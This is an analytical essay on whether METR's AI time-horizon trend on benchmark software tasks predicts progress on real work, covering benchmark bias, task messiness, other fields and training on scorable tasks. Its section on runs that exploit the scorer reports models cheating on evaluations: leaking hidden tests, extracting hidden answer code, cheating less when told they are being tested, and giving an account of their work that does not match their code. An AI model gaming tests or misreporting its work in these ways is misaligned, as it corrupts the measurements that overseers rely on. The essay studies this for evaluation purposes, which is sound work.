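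These checks deal with errors that affect old and new models equally, and a gap factor is such an error only if it stays constant. Redrawing tasks from METR's suite shows how much the result depends on which benchmarkable tasks METR included. But every redrawn suite contains only benchmarkable tasks, so redrawing can't show whether the gap between these tasks and other work is changing.

Epoch AI repeats an observation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that applying a similar method to chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but chess programs did improve for decades on a perfectly scorable task, and nobody could have used their rate of improvement to predict when computers would be able to repair software. Software tasks resemble software jobs much more than chess does, so METR's slope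 should carry over to those jobs better, but estimating how much better requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (Scholl, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the opposing view. To benchmark a problem, someone must already know exactly what would count as a solution, and often how to measure partial progress. Scholl argues that these problems tend to be easier, because a solution whose requirements are already known is usually closer to existing knowledge. There are exceptions, including famous open problems in mathematics. Scholl adds that known requirements also give developers something to train on, so models become unusually good at the tasks that are easy to measure. The combined effect is called "benchmark bias".

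If benchmarkable problems are only easier than other problems, the trend's level is too high, but its slope may be right. If they are also easier to train on, the slope can be wrong too, provided that the advantage from training keeps growing. Scholl doesn't estimate how fast it might grow. More broadly, Scholl questions whether progress on simple tasks can help predict when much harder abilities will arrive, and compares the exercise to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

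A reader replied to Scholl that METR's trend can be reliable without a theory to explain it, like the scaling laws that relate a model's size and training to its performance. That is a fair defence of extrapolating the trend on similar tasks. It leaves open the question of transfer, which Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, describes as how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to score. In the example, if the gap doubles every year, two of every three benchmark doublings carry over.

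The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between the suite's tasks and real work is constant or growing. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, which favours a constant gap, although even the messier half had passed METR's filters. Naam argues from company data that the gap is large and growing. Kwa's position is better supported for tasks like those in the suite. For whole jobs, a growing gap is a serious possibility, and in the running example the difference between a constant gap and one that doubles every year is 14 months.

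To settle the matter, researchers would need to test the same models on the benchmark and on a fixed sample of target work, repeat this as new models appear, and plot log₂ g against release date. A flat line would support Kwa, and a rising one would support the critics. Researchers would have to keep the target tasks out of training data and avoid selecting them for being hard for current models, since later models would then seem to catch up partly because of the selection. Including both short and long tasks would help separate a gap that grows with task length from one that grows for other reasons.

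Measuring the gap's growth rate would take a long time. Suppose each measurement of the gap has a standard error of one doubling, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nine quarterly measurements over two years, with independent errors, would estimate the growth rate with a standard error of about half a doubling per year. That is barely precise enough to distinguish a gap that doubles every year from one that is constant.

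### Choosing and weighting the target work

Researchers have to define "real work" before they can measure a model's gap to it. The term could mean all software jobs, AI research at one company or the whole economy, and the same model has a different gap factor for each. Epoch AI cites an estimate that people can do about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely. A model that did all of those tasks perfectly and no others would have no 50% horizon on the whole economy, though it might have a very long one on office work.

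Targets that sound broad can also be filtered. Mertens and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Their sample covers far more occupations than METR's suite, but it leaves out physical work and anything else a language model could not attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about work inside a single AI company, a narrow target but very relevant to judging whether AI is speeding up AI research.

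Researchers must also decide how much each task counts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Suppose a company has 100 three-hour tasks, 60 of them checks and 40 of them coding, and the agents succeed at the same rates. If every task counts equally, their overall success rate is 57%, so their 50% time horizon would appear to be longer than three hours. If the company pays three times as much for each coding task and weights tasks by pay, the success rate is 43%, and the horizon would appear to be shorter than three hours.

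Weighting tasks by hours instead of counting them leaves the true success rate at each length unchanged, because tasks of equal length contain equal hours. It does change an average taken over tasks of different lengths. If a team has 30 checks of 20 minutes and five coding tasks of six hours, the same success rates average 71% by task count and 39% by hours. The 71% is how often the team gets a usable result, and the 39% is closer to the share of its working time that the agents could cover.

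A task count also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. A manager may record a 60-hour repair as one job or as 30 two-hour jobs. Splitting it makes the tasks shorter and more numerous without changing the work, and it hides the difficulty of connecting the parts. Measuring work by hours or pay is less sensitive to this, but it can understate the importance of one person's brief decision that determines whether months of other people's work is useful.

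METR's analysis also weights its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice of weights as a choice of which distribution of tasks to average over. Equal weight per task represents a task drawn at random from the suite, and equal weight per family represents a task family drawn at random. METR's square-root rule is a compromise between the two. None of the three weights tasks by how many hours people spend on each kind of work or what employers pay for it, so a gap factor measured against any real workplace is partly due to a change of weights.

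The weights also need to stay fixed over time. Suppose the company finds that agents are good at checks and gives them more of these, until checks make up 80 of every 100 three-hour tasks instead of 60. The agents' success rate rises from 57% to 68%, even though their ability at either kind of work hasn't changed. The gap to the benchmark would appear to shrink only because the company had learned which work to give them.

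## What messier tasks and other fields show

Researchers would have to follow the same models on real work for years to directly measure the gap between benchmark trends and real-world trends. An easier test is to keep using benchmarks but change the kind of task. If messy tasks, office software and questions of judgment all showed the same trend as METR's suite, the trend would be more likely to hold for work that no benchmark covers.

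### Messier tasks in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues tested whether length alone explains how hard a task is for models, using a messiness score that counts how many features of real work a task has. They predicted success rates on the HCAST tasks from task length and compared these with the models' actual rates. Models did worse than predicted on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower (a coefficient of −0.081), and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain (an R² of 0.251). If models succeed at 60% of tasks of a certain length, they might succeed at only 20% of equally long tasks that score five points higher on messiness.

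This result is about the level of the trend, and a rough calculation turns it into a gap factor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) puts the average slope of the success curve at about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles. For a model at 50%, the loss of 8 percentage points from one point of messiness has the same effect as lengthening the task by a little over half a doubling, so each point shortens the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR's tasks average 3.2 points. The original billing job, with its 9 to 11 points, would have a horizon 9 to 19 times shorter than the benchmark's, and a research paper that scored 15 would have one nearly 90 times shorter. These figures extrapolate well beyond the messiest task in the suite, so they give only a rough idea of how large the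 gap could be.

When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, they found that performance improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is evidence that moderate messiness doesn't stop progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether messiness slows progress, because the two halves don't differ much in how messy they are.

Suppose the gap between the benchmark and the billing job doubles every year, and each of the roughly seven points of messiness between them contributes equally. If the two halves of the suite differ by three points on average, the gap between their horizons grows by about 0.43 doublings a year, or a factor of 1.8 over two years. The comparison can't cover a much longer period, because the researchers did not score the very short SWAA tasks for messiness, and models from before 2023 were too weak for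 the longer ones. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives the usual error in one model's horizon as about a factor of two in each direction, and the error should be larger for each half of the suite because it has only half the tasks. A slowdown large enough to add more than a year to a forecast could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

Comparing success rates can also mislead in the other direction. A rise from 5% to 15% is three times as large in log-odds as a rise from 45% to 55%. If success rates on both halves rose by the same number of percentage points but the messier half started lower, horizons could have grown faster there.

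Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed attempts, 31 by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by the later o1. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and so failed on harder ones. The researchers noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to find relevant information themselves. An agent can recover only from mistakes it notices, so better recovery should help most on tasks where errors show up promptly, such as clean software tasks.

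Kwa and colleagues also measured horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source software projects. Its developers kept only issues that were well specified and whose solutions a program could check. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the human times. These are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and they may be too low, especially for easier tasks.

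The error would have to be large to explain the whole difference. Suppose the estimated lengths run from 5 minutes to 4 hours, which is 5.6 doublings. For the doubling time to rise to 143 days, the true range would have to contain only about half as many doublings. If the 4-hour estimates are right, the "5-minute" tasks would have to take a contractor about 35 minutes. A sevenfold error is conceivable, because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software, but the error would have to disappear on the longest tasks. SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to the exact rate, though its results don't suggest that progress is slower on real issues than on METR's tasks.

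### Horizons in other fields

METR's July 2025 comparison across fields reused nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some information about how long the tasks take people. It also added self-driving, which it analyzed with a different method, using data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system.

| Field | Main sources | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
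|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, AIME, GPQA | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla data | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR's suite, which then had a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, was in the middle of the first group. Its trend was not specific to one set of software tasks.

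Visual computer use means operating ordinary programs and websites through what appears on the screen. Here the level was very different but the slope was similar, which is the pattern of a constant gap. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would take 23 months to close at a doubling time of four months. METR likewise judged computer use to be about two years behind. Part of the cause may have been as trivial as inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld. If that were the main obstacle, the gap could close suddenly once models learned to click accurately. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page as text, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

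The time horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with three for a benchmark that doubles every four months. A forecaster who applied that software trend to driving would overestimate its time horizon by about 2.4 doublings, or more than fivefold, after one year, even if they started from the correct level.

The growth rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Many public leaderboards give only a model's overall score, and one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and one model scores 70% while its successor scores 90%. With a slope of 0.6, their horizons are about 13 and 77 minutes, an increase of 2.5 doublings. If the true slope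 is 1.2, the horizons are about 10 and 29 minutes, an increase of 1.6 doublings. The assumed slope would then overstate progress by more than half and place the second model's horizon far beyond the longest task.

METR found this error when it tested the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Success there depends strongly on problem length, and the shortcut made the horizon appear to grow too quickly. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it could not check how strongly success depended on task length. The similar growth rate for computer use is therefore much less certain than the large difference in level.

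The human times are also rougher than those in METR's main study. For OSWorld, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations and adjusted them because people completed only 72% of the tasks. For the AIME mathematics contest, it divided the exam's 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to such choices and that any single benchmark's result is noisy.

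The comparison also has a selection effect. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half the models, success fell too slowly as tasks got longer. This rule is sensible, but it removes the fields that fit the method worst, so the remaining fields will look more orderly than work in general. METR also points out that people may build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress in the following months, which would leave out slower fields. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

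### What has changed since 2025

The horizons in the table are now far too short to describe current models. On software tasks, the frontier horizon has grown from about 100 minutes to roughly a working week, or 24 times as long. If the computer-use horizon had stayed 40 to 100 times shorter, it would now be between 24 minutes and an hour. METR did not assume that computer use would keep pace, and its comparison included too few short-horizon fields to tell whether they would catch up or stagnate.

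In its January 2026 note, METR still describes horizons as differing between fields by orders of magnitude. It gives the example of making coffee in the real world, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of only about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's software tasks, about 145 times as long. This ratio should not be applied to physical work in general, because it compares different models and covers only one physical activity.

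Newer evidence also suggests that growth rates have diverged. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models work without external tools. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, the gap between those tasks and software has been growing since the acceleration began, and a comparison from mid-2025 would show only the start of that growth.

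### When length does not predict success

A more basic problem is that on SWE-Lancer, a job's price range had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1. The benchmark contains about 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. METR found the result surprising because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where length does predict success. In the January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa still had no explanation.

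The finding is about price, which is an imperfect measure of hours. A client may pay extra for an urgent repair or offer too little for a tedious one. Suppose hours have a correlation of −0.5 with success, and price is related to success only through hours. If price and hours have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between price and success is −0.25, which would be easy to detect with a thousand jobs. For it to be −0.05, small enough for chance to hide, the correlation between price and hours would have to be only 0.1. So either freelance prices are almost unrelated to the time a job takes, or time predicts difficulty much less well on these jobs than on METR's tasks.

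A narrow range of task lengths could also hide the relationship between length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite, so a benchmark of such tasks would show almost no correlation. But SWE-Lancer's jobs paid more than $700 on average, which at $50 to $100 an hour would be 7 to 14 hours of work, far longer than 30 minutes.

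METR found a clearer failure in questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the model would still answer half the questions correctly for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, an absurd description of its ability. To test whether irrelevant footage was responsible, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a person needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect.

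METR suspects that the number of steps explains the difference. A longer software task usually has more steps, and each is another chance to fail. But a question about a long film may depend on only two or three moments. The same could be true of some paid work, such as reviewing a long contract for one kind of clause. For work like this, METR recommends reporting a plain success rate or, for SWE-Lancer, the share of the available money that a model earns.

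These results say nothing about the level or the slope of METR's trend, only about which kinds of work can have a meaningful horizon.

### Tasks that require judgment

The tests so far have mostly used tasks with answers that a program can check. The two exercises in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues depend on judgment instead, and METR chose them because they are relevant to automating AI research.

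When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, though a rating above the bar apparently doesn't mean that METR would use the design.

The change in grade is evidence that models are getting better at this kind of work, but it doesn't give a growth rate. Neither grade is tied to how long the work takes a person, so nobody can convert the change into doublings and compare it with the trend on software tasks. The grades also depend on the researchers' opinion, and their standard can shift as they see more designs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

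Researchers could come closer to measuring a horizon by giving people different amounts of time for the same assignment, such as two hours, a day and a week. Graders would then compare the human designs with the model's without knowing the source of each. If they preferred the model's design to a two-hour human design but not to a one-day design, the model's horizon on evaluation design would be between two hours and a day. This would be expensive, since METR would have to pay both the designers and the graders.

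The other exercise asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans. METR probably used a dataset that it had already used in September as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the point it attacks is to the position and how successfully it attacks that point, and also gave it an overall rating.

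A model rates the same critiques and is scored on how closely it agrees with the experts. One measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. There is no penalty for ordering a pair as the experts did, and the penalty for reversing a pair is larger when the experts rated the two critiques further apart.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that someone believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of that person's beliefs are true. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches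 a wrong conclusion without much thought. Generally stronger models tended to do better on the dataset, but letting them reason before answering usually did not help.

Experts can agree closely on such questions. For example, four of them gave a critique of approval voting overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35. But one person, Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the standard is not objective. On a dataset like this, human performance can only mean how well one expert's ratings match another's. A model could also gain points just by recognizing the style of a critique, because those written by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

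In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. The software results alone would not have revealed this weakness. METR judged the model's overall progress to be roughly on trend.

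### Why agreement between the tests counts for less

Most of these tests passed the same filters as METR's original suite. The mathematics and science benchmarks are self-contained and require no interaction with other people. The philosophy ratings also passed most of the filters. Experts spent 5 to 15 minutes judging each short critique, but once they had recorded their ratings, a program could score any number of models against them. None of these tasks depends on months of shared history with colleagues.

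Averaging many benchmarks reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose nine benchmarks each measure the growth rate with an independent error of 0.5 doublings per year. The error of their average is about 0.17. If they also share an error of 0.5 because they all passed the same filters, the error of the average is about 0.53, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The agreement across software, mathematics and science is therefore good evidence about intellectual tasks that can be made into benchmarks, but it adds little about other work. METR accepts this point in its comparison across fields. It expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks and does not know whether the difference is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

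The tests that went through fewer of the filters agree less well with METR's suite. The time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was very short, and METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful. Self-driving, the only field in the 2025 comparison that did not come from a benchmark, had by far the slowest growth. A growing gap would produce this result, but driving also depends on cameras, other road users and a reliability standard far above 50%, so the missing filters may not explain the slow growth.

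## How training on scorable tasks affects the trend

The way AI companies train their models could widen the gap between benchmark tasks and other work, because the features that make a task easy to put in a benchmark also make it easy to train on.

### From scoring program to training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the steps that led to a reward more likely. Training on verifiable rewards is a form of this where an automatic check decides the reward. The packaged billing task from earlier would suit this training well, because a laboratory could run it thousands of times and use the hidden tests to score every attempt.

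In a common form of this training, the model attempts a task several times and the program compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the model to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The most useful training tasks are therefore those the model sometimes completes, and benchmark developers look for much the same tasks.

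The rest of the billing job provides no such signal. A program can't easily score the agreement with the finance department, and checking that the fault hasn't returned takes two months, which is far too long to wait for a reward. Newsroom America gives another example, choosing a new research direction, where success is too poorly defined or too slow to confirm for reinforcement learning to apply easily.

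In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, so a gradable benchmark will tend to overestimate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones laboratories train on. Kwa considers this hard to achieve because METR has a small budget for tasks, while the laboratories can buy environments in bulk.

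Training on scorable tasks makes the trend's slope too steep only while each generation of models gets more of this training than the last, or gains more from it. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January 2026 update, attributes the recent faster growth largely to laboratories scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, laboratories can't keep scaling it up as quickly, so the post predicts a return to the older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of about 3.6 months reported in late 2026 shows no such slowdown yet.

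### Test items, familiar topics and broad training

Training could raise a benchmark horizon in several ways, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| What the laboratory trains on | Where scores would be unusually high | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The test items themselves | Tasks that are publicly available | Public tasks against private tasks of the same type and length |
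| Similar tasks on the suite's topics | Every task on those topics, public or private | The suite against scorable tasks on other topics |
| Scorable tasks of all kinds | Every benchmarkable task | Benchmarks against work that people have to judge |

The timing would differ too. If one company trained on test items, its next model would probably jump ahead of the others on those items alone. Broad training would produce steady gains at every company that used it, as would real progress on all kinds of work.

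How serious the error is depends on the work the horizon is used to predict. A model that has memorized the answer to a task may fail a new task of the same kind, so its horizon is wrong even as a measure of software ability. A model that has practised on hundreds of cybersecurity contests has become better at them, and an employer who needs that skill can rely on the result. After broad training on scorable work, the horizon can be accurate for all such work, but it would be a mistake to apply it to management or to the other 58 hours of the billing job.

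### Public and private tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private. In the TH1.1 suite, one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks have public statements and solutions. Each of these comes with a request not to train on it. METR also requires providers that run open-source models on its private tasks to follow a zero data retention policy.

In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR recalculated each model's horizon using only the private tasks. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. A 10% drop is about 0.15 doublings, or less than three weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. If companies had been training heavily on the public tasks, removing them should have lowered horizons consistently and by more, so this is good evidence that memorized test tasks do not explain the trend. But the 80% horizons changed more, and many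 recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a 40% drop, equivalent to about three months of progress. METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0 and 50%, with an average of 25%. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts on one of those four tasks and in every attempt on the other three.

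Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized information about RE-Bench. METR also noted that RE-Bench tasks involve optimization, such as making a program run faster, and that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on other tasks of this type in Anthropic's tests. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can change one model's horizon.

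METR's reading is the most plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so leaving out the public tasks also removes a whole type of task, including several of the longest tasks. A model's horizon would fall just as far if it were simply good at optimization as if it had seen the answers. To separate the two explanations, METR would need new, private optimization tasks of about eight hours each. If Opus 4.6 did as well on those as on RE-Bench, exposure to the public tasks could not be the reason for its performance.

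Optimization tasks are very convenient for training because the agent has a number to improve and can measure it after every change. Keeping test tasks private protects against training on those tasks, but not on similar ones. Even a good result on private optimization tasks would therefore not explain why the model was so strong at optimization.

### Known topics

Training tasks could closely resemble METR's, because the subjects of METR's tasks are more public than the tasks themselves. An appendix to the HCAST paper describes every task, sorted by how long it takes people. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, explains how a laboratory could use this list. Frontier models' horizons were then between one and four hours, and the 2025 suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Most of the HCAST tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning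 engineering. A laboratory could generate practice problems on those topics, or buy them from a data vendor, and a few extra successes would raise its model's horizon noticeably.

The blogger doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Laboratories have commercial reasons to train on coding and machine learning, and OpenAI had openly said it was targeting these abilities in its Codex models. But the blogger argues that because METR measures exactly what the laboratories are working on, its trend is unlikely to hold for other work.

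Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result may show the same effect in reverse. In the 2025 study, the model succeeded at about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six two- to four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. The blogger says that most of the six were cybersecurity contests and suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. This is a guess about six tasks, but if it is right, avoiding cybersecurity training made the model look less capable at long tasks in general.

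The blogger also argues that METR's choice of a logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied by fitting a deliberately crude straight line to the same data, which also produced an exponential trend. The employee attributed this to task lengths in the suite being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a steady rate. The blogger largely accepted this and agreed that the match between the suite's topics and the laboratories' priorities was the bigger risk. One of the 2025 study's authors also put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people overrate time horizons.

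The reply about the curve doesn't address the worry about topics, because scores that rise steadily as laboratories keep adding practice problems would produce an exponential trend under either curve. But the post only establishes that laboratories had the opportunity and a motive to do this. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test models on equally long scorable tasks on topics that laboratories have little reason to train on.

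WeirdML V2, the scorable benchmark on which progress did not clearly speed up, comes close to such a test. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work without external tools. If so, being scorable is not enough for fast progress, and laboratories also have to train on similar tasks.

### Runs that exploit the scorer

Training on automatic checks complicates the measurement. The reward depends only on whether the check passes, so training also strengthens any trick that passes the check without solving the task. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one run, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed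 the expected answer.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which a model may have cheated. Reviewers then correct the scores, and the standard rule is to count cheating as failure. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

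| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol falls slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which is several months older. Counting cheating as success would make its figure more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6.

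Each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it did not do. Excluding them can bias the results because models don't cheat at random, and in this case it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, partly from scores on other benchmarks and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but a judgment based partly on the trend is not independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

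Cheating also affects the trend's slope if its frequency changes between models. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60% of tasks of a certain length but cheats on 30% of its attempts, whether or not it could solve the task. Under the standard rule, its success rate is 42%. A successor with the same ability that cheats on only 10% of attempts scores 54%. With a slope β of 0.6, that difference more than doubles the estimated horizon. A rise in cheating would instead hide progress.

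Differences of this size do occur. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30% on a benchmark of environments that tempt models to cheat. These are early results from a few days' work, and Fable 5.2's lower rate may be partly an effect of being tested. In one environment, adding a sentence that described it as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

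Cheating can also be hard to detect. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the numbers used in the code didn't match the ones in that account. A reviewer who trusted the account would have scored those runs as successes. Cheating that METR misses raises a horizon under any of the three rules.

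### How much carries over

Skills learned on scorable tasks may also help with other tasks. An agent that has practised reading error messages, testing its guesses and abandoning failed approaches should be better at the unfiltered billing job too. If the whole gain from training carries over, the benchmark's slope is also accurate for those other tasks.

The gap would grow if only part of the gain carried over. If 80% did, three benchmark doublings a year would widen the gap by 0.6 doublings a year. The gap would stay constant only if the whole gain carried over or laboratories made up the difference with other kinds of training.

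*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tests whether models do better on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. The researcher had GPT-5.4 inspect each HCAST and RE-Bench task and grade it on about 25 features, including whether it resembled typical training tasks and whether an agent could easily check its exact score. The researcher then compared these grades with the differences between four models' actual success rates and the rates predicted from task length. If training had made the models unusually good at familiar, checkable tasks, they should have succeeded on those tasks more often than predicted.

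The results were mostly null, with small and imprecise effects. One of the three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising had the opposite effect to the one predicted. Only one feature in the wider set was significant, and barely so, on one of the measures. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

This is weak support for transfer. Nearly all the tasks are scorable software work, so the comparison leaves out most of the variation that matters. The method also measures each model against its own success curve, so if training had improved a model's performance on every task in the suite, the whole curve would have risen and the departures from it would have stayed the same. The researcher still believes models are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. The researcher's best guess is that they do best when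 a task is close to their training data or when they can improve a solution step by step.

Growth rates give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour horizons by August 2025, because software tasks are so easy to verify. GPT-5, released that month, reached just over two hours. The doubling time had fallen from a historical 210 days to around 135, without any very large jumps. If all of this speed-up came from training that helped only on scorable tasks, and other work kept improving at the old rate, the gap between them would have been doubling about once a year. At the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, it would double every seven or eight months. Both figures assume that none of the extra gains transferred to other work,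 so the real rate should be lower unless the gap was already growing before the speed-up.

Some observations from real work suggest that transfer is incomplete. In an April 2025 comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, someone who worked with METR's code gave their impression that the gap between models' ability on well-defined tasks and their usefulness in that code was growing. This is only one person's impression. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. That comparison covers only four months and derives the METR figures from an index of other benchmarks, so errors in the conversion could account for some of the difference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none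 met Epoch's standard for an employee. That shows there was a gap in November 2026, but the gap could have been shrinking.

More realistic training environments could narrow the gap. A laboratory could put the billing fault into a large body of code with years of records, and use a second language model to simulate the finance department. An agent trained there would practise finding context and asking questions, which METR's suite hardly tests, so its horizon on real work could grow faster than its benchmark horizon. The commenter who saw the gap growing in 2025 expected the pattern to break at some point, possibly because of better use of reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. Realistic training is harder to set up when the outcome is hard to score, because someone still has to decide, for example, whether the agreement on refunds was a good one.

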